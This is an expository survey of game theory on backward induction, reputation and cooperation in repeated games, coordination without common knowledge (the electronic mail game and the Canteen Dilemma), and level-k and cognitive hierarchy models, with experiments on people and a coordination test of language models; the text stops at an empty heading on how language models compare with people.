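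A similar argument applies to the prisoner's dilemma repeated for a fixed number of rounds, if each player correctly predicts the other's strategy. In the last round in which either player might cooperate, that player would gain by defecting and would lose nothing later, because the other player will defect in every remaining round anyway. So there can be no such round, and, as *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* notes, every Nash equilibrium of the game leads to defection in every round.

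Aumann points out that his shortcut does not work for every game, because common knowledge of rationality at reached points does not always lead to the backward-induction outcome. The shortcut also doesn't help Ben if Ana continues. What he thought he knew at the start was then false, and he needs a new view of her. The theorem is sound, but it describes players who never surprise each other, so it offers little guidance to an agent whose partner has just done something unexpected.

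### How a small doubt restores cooperation

Return to the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and suppose that Ana thinks Ben follows one of two strategies. Either he defects in every round, or he cooperates until she defects and defects from then on. She compares constant defection with a plan to cooperate for nine rounds, as long as Ben does, and then defect in the tenth. Her totals are:

| Ana's plan | Ben always defects | Ben cooperates until crossed |
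|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 10 | 14 |
| **Cooperate until round ten** | 9 | 32 |

By cooperating, she loses 1 if Ben always defects and gains 18 if he cooperates until she defects. Cooperating is the better plan if the chance of the second case is above 1 in 19, or about 5%. For *N* rounds, the gain is 2*N* − 2 and the threshold is 1/(2*N* − 1), which is one third for two rounds and about half a percent for a hundred.

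This calculation is simplified, because a rational Ben would follow neither strategy. Foreseeing that Ana will defect in round ten, he could defect in round nine, which would restart the backward argument. To show that cooperation can survive, a theorist has to let both players reason about each other's doubts.

Kreps and colleagues do this in their main model, where Ana thinks there is a small chance that Ben can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise he is rational, and he knows which type he is. They look for a sequential equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is best from every point in the game onwards, given beliefs that the player updates from the moves so far. They prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on the payoffs and on how likely Ana thinks it is that Ben can only play tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game.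 So in a long enough game, the players cooperate in almost every round.

A rational Ben cooperates because he gains if Ana takes him for a tit-for-tat player. The proof is easier to follow if we subtract 1 from each payoff and halve the result. The payoffs are then 0 for mutual defection, 1 for mutual cooperation, 2 for defecting alone and −½ for cooperating alone. Let *q* be the probability Ana currently assigns to Ben being a tit-for-tat player, and *n* the number of rounds left.

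- If Ben defects after Ana has cooperated, he gives himself away. The backward argument then applies in full and both defect until the end, so Ben gets at most 2 now and nothing later.
- Ana can always cooperate until Ben defects, and defect from then on. If she cooperated in the previous round, this plan guarantees her an average of at least *qn* − ½. If she defected in the previous round, she can still count on at least *q*(*n* − 1) − 1.
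- If Ben imitates tit-for-tat, his total never differs from hers by more than 2½, so he too can count on a large payoff when many rounds remain. Cooperating now and imitating tit-for-tat afterwards is worth at least *q*(*n* − 2) − 4 to him.

Ben therefore keeps cooperating as long as Ana does and *q*(*n* − 2) is greater than 6. If Ana's doubt is 5%, this holds while more than 122 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the result guarantees cooperation in at least the first 877, provided the players do not settle on an equilibrium when another would make one of them better off without making the other worse off.

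The proof thus doesn't show that players would cooperate in a game of ten rounds with a 5% doubt, but its limits are too loose to rule cooperation out. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, Ana is certain that Ben plays tit-for-tat. The formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, but defection should occur only in the last one.

The doubt can also be about what the other player knows. Suppose Ben is rational and Ana knows it, but Ben is not sure that she knows. He then imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she pretends to be deceived because she profits too. Kreps and colleagues add another layer, in which Ben knows that Ana knows, but Ana is not sure that he does. The players still cooperate until near the end. The same holds for further layers, so cooperation can survive many layers of shared knowledge that Ben is rational, as long as this is not common knowledge.

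Some kinds of doubt do less to sustain cooperation. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to lone defection. In one equilibrium, the players then cooperate until the last few rounds, but in others they do not. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout. Even if each player were certain that the other prefers mutual cooperation, they would be in a stag hunt, which still requires trust. Doubt about when the game ends can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

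### What people do

People have cooperated in finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas since the first experiment, which Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran in 1950. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five later experiments with 340 subjects in total. In each experiment, people played a game of fixed length several times, with a new partner each time. In the last game, 13% to 14% of subjects cooperated in round one if the game had two rounds, and 67% to 93% did if it had ten.

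Many researchers explain this by the difficulty of reasoning backwards through more rounds. But a longer game also makes cooperation more valuable, as in the calculation with the two types of Ben. Embrey and colleagues measure this effect in almost the same way, by calculating how confident a player must be that the partner will cooperate until the player defects, rather than always defect, for the same cooperative strategy to be the player's better choice. Their cooperative player does not plan to defect in the last round, so for ten rounds with Ana and Ben's payoffs the required confidence is 1 in 17 instead of 1 in 19.

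To separate the two explanations, they ran an experiment with students at New York University. Each student played 20 or 30 games, either all four rounds long or all eight. Each player earned 51 points a round for mutual cooperation and 39 for mutual defection. In the "easy" version, a lone defector got 63 and a lone cooperator 22. In the "difficult" version, those scores were 87 and 5. The table shows the confidence that these payoffs imply, followed by the share of students who cooperated in the first and last rounds. The arrows compare games 1–15 with games 16–30.

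| Version | Rounds | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 100% | 29% → 20% | 4% → 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 41% | 49% → 57% | 8% → 4% |
| Easy | 4 | 41% | 49% → 45% | 10% → 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 19% | 80% → 88% | 9% → 3% |

Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game required the same confidence in one's partner. If people cooperated because they could not reason back far enough, they should have cooperated more in the eight-round game. But cooperation rates in round one were statistically indistinguishable. At least at the start of a game, students seem to have responded to the value of cooperation and their trust in their partner, and the number of backward steps made little difference.

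Backward induction describes how play changed with experience better than how it began. Students increasingly adopted what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies, in which a player cooperates until a chosen round or until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fit such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. The best response to a partner who plans to start defecting in round seven is to start in round six, which repeats one step of the backward argument. Among pairs that got past round one, the most common round for the first defection became earlier by about one round for every ten games.

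This also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether people learn to defect sooner. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. As they settle on threshold strategies, they defect less in the early rounds, which can hide the breakdown of cooperation spreading back from the last round. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a ten-round experiment designed to test the reputation model of Kreps and colleagues directly. Cooperation in round one rose from 36% in the first game to 86% in the last, while cooperation in round ten fell from 14% to zero.

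Andreoni and Miller concluded that the reputation model seemed to predict behaviour well. Embrey and colleagues give it a smaller role. They fitted a learning model to each of their students and simulated much longer experience. Removing the most cooperative students made cooperation unravel only somewhat faster. Students also changed their expectations considerably from one game to the next, which the reputation model does not describe. These results fit better with economist Roy Radner's 1986 proposal that players are content to come close to their highest possible payoff. In the easy eight-round game, several thresholds gave nearly the same payoff, so students who stopped cooperating a round or two too late lost little and had little reason to change.

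In simulations of that game, cooperation in round one could stay above 80% even after 1,000 games, though it was still slowly declining. When Embrey and colleagues gave the same simulated students the difficult payoffs without changing how they learned, overall cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

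## When no finite depth of shared knowledge makes coordination safe

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the backward argument starts from the last round, where rational players defect whatever happened before. A similar argument can start from a situation in which a joint action is bound to fail. It then extends to situations in which the action would succeed and both players know it, because each must allow for what the other may think.

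### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, adapted an older puzzle from computer science about two generals who can communicate only by unreliable messengers. The payoffs below come from a version in Strzalecki (2014), *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*. Ana and Ben command two armies, and the enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak. Anyone who attacks a strong enemy gets −2, and anyone who holds back gets 0. If the enemy is weak, the payoffs are:

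| Enemy weak | Ben attacks | Ben holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana attacks** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Ana holds back** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

When the enemy is weak, the generals face a kind of stag hunt, in which a general should attack only if they think the other is more than two-thirds likely to attack.

Only Ana learns how strong the enemy is. If it is weak, her computer automatically sends Ben a message. His computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of getting lost, say 1%, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each general then sees how many messages their own computer sent and decides whether to attack. Neither can tell whether their last message or the reply to it got lost.

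With a 1% loss rate, an average of 99 messages arrive when the enemy is weak, and each adds a layer of shared knowledge. Even so, neither general ever attacks:

1. If Ana knows that the enemy is strong, she holds back.
2. Suppose Ben has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong, or it is weak and Ana's first message got lost. A strong enemy is 100 times as likely, so he holds back.
3. Suppose Ana has sent one message and heard nothing. Either her message got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and Ben's reply got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The probability that her message got lost is therefore 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. In that case Ben has received nothing and holds back. She is less than half sure that he will attack, so she holds back too.
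4. Suppose Ben has received one message and no answer to his confirmation. It is slightly more likely than not that his confirmation got lost. Ana would then be in the position described in step 3, so he holds back.
5. The same reasoning applies after every further message.

If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, attacking together would be an equilibrium. A more reliable network delivers more messages but doesn't help, because the sender of the last message still faces nearly even odds that it was lost. Rubinstein found this paradoxical and grouped it with the centipede game and the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. He suspected that theory and intuition conflict in these games because "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning".

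*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) separates two problems that the puzzle combines. One arises if the generals insist on a plan under which they sometimes attack together and never attack alone. No such plan exists if every message can get lost. Suppose some number of messages were enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message can't know whether it arrived, and if it didn't, too few messages got through.

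If the generals accept a small risk, Ana can attack whenever the enemy is weak, and Ben can attack if he has received at least one message. With a 1% loss rate, they would attack together 99% of the time when the enemy is weak. But if Ana hears nothing back, she does better not to attack. Ben can foresee this, so he wants a second message before he attacks, and the unravelling starts again. Morris and Shin therefore expect coordination to be easier for processors that follow a fixed protocol than for people who each pursue their own interests.

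Ana abandons the plan because she loses nothing by holding back, even if Ben then attacks alone. If both generals lost 2 whenever only one attacked, she would keep to the plan as long as fewer than a third of messages failed to arrive.

The result does not depend on the odd exchange of automatic confirmations. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) shows that it also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

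### The Canteen Dilemma

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) introduces a game with the same structure but no messages. Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. They would like to have coffee together, but they have time only if both arrive before 9:00. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later has to go to the office.

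If Ana arrives at 8:50, she knows that she is in time, but Ben may arrive too late, at 9:00. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both are in time, but Ben may have arrived at 8:50, in which case he doesn't know that both are in time. If she arrives at 8:30, she knows that both of them know they are both in time. Each ten minutes earlier adds a layer, so a player who arrives at 8:10 knows that the fact that both are in time is shared knowledge to depth 4. Earlier buses would add more layers but never produce common knowledge.

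The only way for Ana and Ben to guarantee that they meet is for both always to go to the office. Suppose Ana goes to the canteen when she arrives at 8:10. Ben then has to go there when he arrives at 8:20, because Ana may have arrived at 8:10. By the same reasoning, Ana has to go there at 8:30, Ben at 8:40, Ana at 8:50 and Ben at 9:00, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 must go to the office. The chain reaches 9:00 from any earlier starting time, so any strategy that includes the canteen leaves someone there alone for at least one pair of arrival times.

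Whether coffee is worth that risk depends on the penalties. Each player starts with a $10 bonus and loses some of it every round. The penalty depends partly on how certain players say they are that their colleague will make the same choice. At the highest certainty, a player loses 1 cent if they meet in the canteen, 2 cents if both go to the office, and $9.21 if they miss each other. Two players who always go to the office with that certainty lose 20 cents each over ten rounds and keep $9.80.

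If both go to the canteen whenever they arrive before 9:00, they miss each other when one comes at 8:50 and the other at 9:00. That is 2 of the 12 equally likely combinations, so a player who always states the highest certainty can expect to have $8.46 left after one round. Players lose less if they admit doubt, but even if both state the lowest certainty at 8:50 and 9:00, this plan costs them about 41 cents a round on average, roughly twenty times as much as always going to the office.

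Elimination does not leave the office as the only choice, however. A general who holds back gets 0 whatever the other does, but a colleague who goes to the office alone gets the same penalty as one who goes to the canteen alone. If Ben goes to the canteen at 8:40, Ana has an even chance of finding him there when she arrives at 8:50, and she does no better by going to the office, so going to the canteen whenever it is before 9:00 is also an equilibrium. The office plan is better for the pair, but Ana has a reason to follow it only if she expects Ben to.

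### How people played

Bolander and colleagues tested 802 people. Of these, 680 played up to ten rounds for money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The other 122 were students at the Technical University of Denmark, who played up to 30 rounds with a notional $30. A game ended when one player's bonus ran out.

On Mechanical Turk, 52.8% of participants lost their whole bonus, compared with 17.5% and 31% in the two student groups. Only 46 of the 340 Mechanical Turk pairs finished ten rounds with money left. The average bonus there was $2.36, and participants lost an average of $1.59 a round, about as much as a pair would lose by always going to the canteen before 9:00 with complete confidence.

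About 90% of participants went to the canteen at 8:40 and about half did at 8:50, so they distinguished between knowing that they were in time and knowing that both they and their colleague were. Experience did little to change their choices. Mechanical Turk participants chose the canteen slightly less often after missing a colleague, but the later misses happened at earlier arrival times.

After the game, participants said what time would be safe for the canteen if they could have agreed on one beforehand. About three quarters named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and fewer than 4% gave the correct answer, that no time is safe. When asked whether it would be common knowledge that both colleagues were in time if they arrived at 8:10, 89% said yes. Bolander and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have understood "common knowledge" in its looser everyday sense, so the question about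 a safe time is better evidence.

They offer two explanations. Participants may not be able to take each other's perspective enough times to see the advantage of always going to the office. Or they may see it, at least vaguely, but doubt that their colleague will, and so try to guess what the colleague will do. The answers about a safe time support the first explanation, because an agreement beforehand would have removed most of the doubt about the colleague.

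The choices during the game fit the second explanation just as well. A participant who arrived at 8:40 could expect to find the colleague in the canteen about 70% of the time, so going there was the better choice. Working out the whole argument was of little use to one player alone, who would have missed most colleagues on early mornings by always going to the office.

### How close to common knowledge is close enough

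Coordination sometimes needs only a single layer of shared knowledge, even though 99 layers were not enough for the generals in the electronic mail game. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way. Suppose the mediator sends each general one message if the enemy is weak, and each message independently has a 1% chance of getting lost. A general who receives a message is 99% sure that the other did too, which is well above two thirds. They can therefore attack whenever they receive the message, although neither knows that the other knows the enemy is weak.

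Common *p*-belief, a concept from *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989), explains the difference. It replaces knowledge with belief of at least a given probability *p*. A fact is common *p*-belief when each player considers it at least *p* likely, considers it at least *p* likely that all of them do, and so on without end.

We can establish this without checking endless layers. An event is *p*-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that it has. A fact is common *p*-belief if a *p*-evident event has happened and, whenever that event happens, everyone believes the fact with probability at least *p*. With the mediator, the event is that both messages arrive. Whenever they do, each general is 99% sure that they have, so the enemy's weakness is common 99%-belief.

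In the electronic mail game, no such event exists for any *p* of one half or more. Any set of situations in which the enemy is weak includes one with the fewest messages. In that situation, one of the generals can't tell it apart from the situation just before it, which lies outside the set, and thinks the earlier one more likely. This general therefore gives the set a probability below one half.

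How high *p* has to be depends on the payoffs. Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, calls an equilibrium *p*-dominant if each player's strategy is a best response whenever that player is at least *p* sure that the others will play theirs. If the players have common *p*-belief that they face a game with such an equilibrium, they can play it.

In the stag hunt, the threshold for hunting stag is ¾, meaning that it is a best response for a player who is at least three quarters sure that the other will hunt stag too. Suppose that deer pass through the forest only on some days, and that on those days a ranger sends each hunter a separate message. If each message has at least a 75% chance of arriving, the hunters can hunt stag whenever they receive one. Common ¾-belief makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it, because hunting hare every day is still an equilibrium.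 Hunting hare together has a threshold of only ¼, so the hunters can keep doing it despite much more doubt about each other.

Morris and Shin report that when each player has finitely many choices, common *p*-belief with *p* close to 1 is necessary and sufficient for nearly perfect coordination. Even with such belief, coordination can fail when players choose from a continuous range. They describe a game in which everyone wants to act as much like the others as possible, and the best action for the group varies with circumstances. Even if the best action is common *p*-belief with *p* very close to 1, the only equilibrium is to take the same action in all circumstances. They conclude that groups will find it especially hard to coordinate on conventions with very many possibilities, such as languages.

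### How slight noise selects the safe choice

In global games, which the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, each player sees the payoffs with a slight private error. In a stag hunt of this kind, hunting stag still pays 4 with a partner and 0 alone, but the value of a hare, *x*, varies widely from day to day, and each hunter sees *x* with a small error of their own. If *x* is above 4, hare strictly dominates stag. If *x* is below 0, perhaps because the hares are diseased, stag strictly dominates hare.

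A hunter who sees a value of 4 thinks there is about an even chance that the other has seen more than 4 and will hunt hare. Stag is then worth at most about 2 to her, so she hunts hare. Knowing this, a hunter who sees slightly less than 4 also hunts hare, and the argument repeats for lower values until it reaches 2, where an even chance that the other will hunt stag makes the two choices equally good. Similar reasoning, starting from low values, shows that hunters choose stag when they see anything below 2. At the original value of 3 they therefore hunt hare, although both can see that hunting stag together would pay more. If the payoffs were common knowledge, hunting stag together and hunting hare together would both be equilibria at that value, but when each hunter sees the value with even a tiny private error, only the safe outcome, hunting hare, remains an equilibrium.

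This selection requires very deep reasoning. If nobody's error exceeds 0.01, two hunters' readings differ by at most 0.02, so each round of the argument can extend the range of readings at which they hunt hare by only 0.02, and getting from 4 down to 3 takes at least 50 rounds. Smaller errors require even more rounds, so players who reason only a few layers deep may behave much as they would with no error. Strzalecki suggests using models of limited depth to examine how far such results depend on unlimited reasoning.

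### Players who stop reasoning

Strzalecki applies such a model to the electronic mail game. A level *k* player can reason through *k* steps and believes that the other player can manage fewer. A level 0 player attacks regardless of the messages. At level 1, Ana attacks whenever she knows that the enemy is weak, and Ben attacks if he has received at least one message.

Now suppose that Ana is at level 2, has sent one message and has heard nothing. If Ben is at level 0, he will attack anyway. If he is at level 1, he will attack only if her message arrived, which has a probability of just under one half. She needs to be more than two thirds sure that he will attack, so she attacks if she thinks the probability that he is at level 1 is below (2 − ε)/3, or just under two thirds.

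If every player assumes that the other is exactly one level below, the unravelling continues as depth increases. At level *k*, Ana attacks only after more than *k*/2 messages, so no number of messages is enough for players of every depth. Strzalecki proves that the unravelling stops if deep reasoners give enough weight to partners far shallower than themselves. Players of every depth can then attack after some finite number of messages. This holds even if some players have unlimited depth and know how many others do, provided these players make up less than a third of the population. So a player's belief about the partner's depth can matter more than the player's own depth.

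The proof depends on what level 0 players do. It still works if they wait for any fixed number of messages before attacking. But if they never attack, nobody else does either.

Strzalecki compares these predictions with an experiment that the economist Colin Camerer described in a 2003 book. Subjects played a version of the game repeatedly, with changing partners and a cap on messages. Early on, few subjects held back from attacking, and none did after six or more messages. With experience, they waited for more messages before attacking, until they needed more than the cap allowed and coordination broke down. They may have learned how others reasoned, or begun to think further ahead themselves.

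The evidence on learning is mixed. Experience did not lead participants in the Canteen Dilemma to choose the office, but Strzalecki notes that subjects in similar coordination games have behaved differently. The payoffs may explain the difference, because a nervous general loses nothing by holding back, while a colleague who goes to the office alone receives the full penalty.

### Language models with equal, unequal and missing knowledge

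*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can coordinate by tracking what a partner knows. In the Sally-Anne test, a child hears a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and has to say where Sally will look for it. Models may pass such tests because they have seen many similar stories in training.

In the new test, two copies of the same model each receive a profession and a list of four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one case a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The word they should choose depends on what they know about each other:

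| What the players know | Expected word | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor knows the other's profession | scalpel | The surgeon can't know that the partner is a tailor, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It has no link to either profession |

The researchers ran 1,260 games with 14 models, using ten pairs of professions and three prompts. One prompt asked for an answer only, another for step-by-step reasoning, and the third for reasoning about what each player knew. Two players choosing at random would agree on the expected word in about 6% of games.

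Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on the expected word almost every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. Most of the other models did so in fewer than half of the games with equal knowledge and in about 20% to 30% with unequal knowledge. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all the models failed without a prompt to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled. With that prompt, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games.

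When the players' knowledge was unequal, the better-informed player usually caused the failure. The tailor would choose "fabric" or "stitches", as though the surgeon knew the other player was a tailor. When neither knew the other's profession, at least one player usually chose the word for its own profession. In their written reasoning, the models often credited the partner with knowledge it did not have, or ignored the prompt's description of what the partner knew. In many other failed games, the models described both players' knowledge correctly and still did not coordinate.

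These mistakes occur at much shallower depths than those in the Canteen Dilemma. Rocca and colleagues say that the prompts make it common knowledge who knows what, but each player reads its own prompt, and the prompts state only the first few layers. Those layers are enough here because, unlike an attack on a strong enemy, no word is bound to fail, so no chain of doubt starts. The tailor only has to consider what the surgeon knows, and the surgeon has to expect the tailor to do so. Most participants in the Canteen Dilemma reasoned that far but went wrong at later layers.

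The results are preliminary. Each model played only ten games for each combination of knowledge and prompt, and no people took the test for comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model among the 14, also wrote the word lists and judged the models' reasoning. Each model played only against a copy of itself, so both players had the same word associations, an advantage that two different models might not have.

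## Players who reason a fixed number of steps, and how their depth is measured

The players in Strzalecki's version of the electronic mail game reason through a fixed number of steps. Economists built models of this kind in the 1990s to explain how people play a game for the first time. The standard test is a group version of the guessing game, in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Repeated elimination leads to 0 here too, but few people guess 0 on their first attempt.

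### The level-k model

The level-k model assigns each player a whole number *k*. A level 0 player considers nobody else and follows a fixed or random rule. A level 1 player best-responds to level 0, a level 2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. If *a*ₖ is the action of a level *k* player, and BR(*x*) is the best response when everyone else chooses *x*, then

*a*ₖ = BR(*a*ₖ₋₁) for *k* = 1, 2, 3, …

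In the guessing game, theorists usually assume that level 0 players choose at random, so their guesses average 50. In a large group, one guess hardly moves the average, so a player's best response is two thirds of the average they expect from the others. A level *k* player expects the others to be at level *k* − 1 and therefore guesses *a*ₖ = 50 × (2/3)ᵏ, which is 33.3 at level 1, 22.2 at level 2 and 14.8 at level 3. A player has to reach level 10 to guess below 1.

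In the model, a level 3 player, for example, is certain that everyone else is at level 2, and never considers that some might guess at random or also be at level 3. In a group with several levels, most players are therefore wrong about the others.

### The cognitive hierarchy model

In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published an alternative in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. Let *f*(*j*) be the share of the population at level *j*. A level *k* player leaves out everyone at level *k* or above and scales up the remaining shares until they add up to 1. The weight it gives to level *j* is

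*g*ₖ(*j*) = *f*(*j*) / [*f*(0) + *f*(1) + … + *f*(*k* − 1)],

and its guess is two thirds of the average it then expects:

*s*ₖ = ⅔ × [*g*ₖ(0)*s*₀ + *g*ₖ(1)*s*₁ + … + *g*ₖ(*k* − 1)*s*ₖ₋₁].

The shares usually follow a Poisson distribution, *f*(*j*) = e^(−τ) τʲ / *j*!, where τ is the average level in the population. If τ is 1.5, level 1 has 1.5 times as many players as level 0. A level 2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% to be at level 1. It expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so it guesses 26.7, whereas the level-k model predicts 22.2.

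| Level | Guess in the level-k model | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Guess in the hierarchy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 22% | 50 |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33% | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 25% | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 13% | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 5% | 22.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | – | 22.3 |

In the hierarchy model, guesses fall as players reason more steps, but level off at about 22.3. The population's average guess is 33.5, and two thirds of that is 22.3, so the deepest players come closest to the winning number. A guess of 22 can therefore come from someone who stops after two steps, or from someone who could keep reasoning indefinitely but knows how many others stop early.

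*Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) places the two models at opposite ends of one scale. It multiplies the weight that a level *k* player puts on level *j* by *t*ᵏ⁻ʲ, where *t* is a number from 0 to 1 that describes how representative a sample of the population the player sees. At *t* = 1, this gives the cognitive hierarchy model. As *t* approaches 0, all the weight moves to the level just below the player's own, as in the level-k model. With *t* = ½ and τ = 1.5, a level 2 player expects a quarter of the others to be at level 0 and guesses 25. Such a player might be a seller whose dashboard shows mostly rivals of similar skill, and who reasons correctly from that unrepresentative sample.

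### Why a player may stop early

Someone who guesses 33 may be able to reason further. The economists Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta proposed in 2016 that players weigh the effort of another step against what they expect to gain from it. On this account, the same player may stop at level 1 when the prize is small and go on to level 3 when it is large.

A player may also stop because it expects the others to stop. Someone who has worked out the whole argument for 0, but expects everyone else to guess 33, should guess 22. Ebrahimi and colleagues point out that Alaoui and Penta treat a player's own depth and its belief about the others' depth as separate quantities, each of which can change with the stakes and with what the player knows about the opponent. The player's choice reveals only the lower of two limits: the number of steps it can or will take, and one step more than it expects from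 the others.

Beliefs about the other player matter much less if only two people play. Two thirds of their average always lies below the midpoint between their guesses, so the lower guess wins. A guess of 0 can't lose, and no belief about the opponent makes another guess better. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses data from an experiment that Brit Grosskopf and Rosemarie Nagel ran with the two-player version. Only about 10% of 132 students and 36% of 130 professionals with extensive knowledge of game theory guessed 0. Most people in both groups evidently missed the argument, so low expectations of other people can't fully explain shallow play.

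### How different fields count the steps

Research on theory of mind counts much the same steps, but starts from different numbers. Researchers who use the cognitive science term "depth of mentalising" often start counting at −1.

| What the player does | Level *k* | Order of theory of mind | Depth of mentalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed or random rule | 0 | None | −1 |
| Predicts the others' actions without modelling how they reason | 1 | ToM-0 | 0 |
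| Expects the others to predict actions in this way | 2 | ToM-1 | 1 |
| Expects the others to reason like the player in the row above | 3 | ToM-2 | 2 |

Levels of reasoning and orders of theory of mind match only loosely. A level 1 player assumes that the others follow a particular rule, whereas a ToM-0 agent usually learns from the others' past moves and so has little information in the first round. Some authors also call a purely random player ToM-0, which shifts the whole theory-of-mind column by one row. Higher-order agents often divide their expectations among several lower orders and revise them during play, so they resemble players in the cognitive hierarchy model more than level-k players. Theory of mind also covers beliefs about facts as well as choices, and it applies outside games. For example, a child who passes the Sally-Anne test has attributed a false belief to Sally.

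### How deeply people reason

In Nagel's 1995 experiment, players' first guesses at two thirds of the average had a mean of 36.7. Many people guessed close to 33 or 22, and others guessed around 50 or higher. The mean is a poor guide to any one player's depth, because it falls between level 0 (50) and level 1 (33) even though few players may have reasoned their way to a guess near it.

In a study published in 2006, Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford made the levels easier to tell apart by having 88 people each play 16 different two-player guessing games, in which the players had different ranges and multipliers. Suppose Ana must guess between 100 and 900 and aims at half Ben's guess, while Ben must guess between 100 and 500 and aims at one and a half times hers. If level 0 players choose at random from their range, Ana's guesses at levels 1, 2 and 3 are 150, 250 and 112.5. In equilibrium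 she guesses 100 and he guesses 150. One guess may match a level by accident, but a person who matches the same level in game after game probably reasons at that level.

The 11–20 game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, needs almost no arithmetic. Two players each ask for an amount of money from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for one less than the other receives an extra 20. Asking for 20 is the obvious choice for someone who ignores the opponent, so it serves as level 0. The best response to 20 is 19, which pays 39. The best response to 19 is 18, and so on. Most of the 108 participants asked for 18 or 17, which corresponds to two or three steps of reasoning.

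Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to data from all three experiments. Their estimate of τ, the average number of steps, is 0 for Nagel's game with two thirds of the average, 1.8 for Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games, and just over 3 for the 11–20 game. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0 to 1.1 for Nagel's game and 0.8 to 3 for Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games. The model's Poisson distribution has a single peak, so it fits badly when choices cluster around several levels. An estimate of 0 for Nagel's game does not mean that everyone guessed at random.

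These experiments involved different people, but Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber showed in 2015 that depth also varies when the same people play different games. A person's measured level in one game is therefore weak evidence about their level in another.

### Measuring depth without a level 0

A level-k estimate depends on what level 0 players are assumed to do. If they guess 50 on average, a guess of 44.4 falls between level 0 and level 1. If a player instead believes that level 0 players guess 100, 44.4 is the level 2 guess.

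Researchers can avoid this assumption by using games that players can solve by repeated elimination and counting how many rounds an action survives. In the two-thirds game, a guess of 50 survives one round, 33.3 survives two and 22.2 survives three. Someone who guesses 50 is not acting on the belief that everyone else is rational, whatever they think of beginners. A low guess is harder to interpret. A player may guess 1 after many layers of reasoning, or because they expect the others to guess 1 or 2.

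In 2015 Terri Kneeland used ring games to separate the layers of reasoning more cleanly. Four players sit in a ring, and each player's payoff depends on their own choice and the next player's. The fourth player has a strictly dominant strategy, so they need no belief about anyone. The third player can find the right choice if they believe the fourth is rational. The second needs two layers of belief, and the first needs three.

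Each person plays every position in two versions of the game, which differ only in the fourth player's payoffs. A person in the first position therefore has a reason to change their choice between versions only if their reasoning about the other players extends to the fourth.

Researchers can also control what people believe about their opponents. In Taiwan, nearly 300 students played ring games and guessing games against computers they knew were fully rational, and against choices that other students had made earlier. In the ring games, more than 97% chose correctly in the fourth position. In each of the other positions, the share who made the equilibrium choice was 10 to 15 percentage points higher against the computers. In the guessing games, the equilibrium guess was 13 to 16 points more common against the computers. So some students could reason further than they chose to against other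 people.

Many players still failed against the computers. In the first position of the ring games, 38% chose the action with the best worst-case payoff in both versions. They may have lost track of the argument or doubted that the computers would play as described. An action therefore may not reveal the reasoning behind it, even when players' beliefs are partly controlled.

### How language models compare with people

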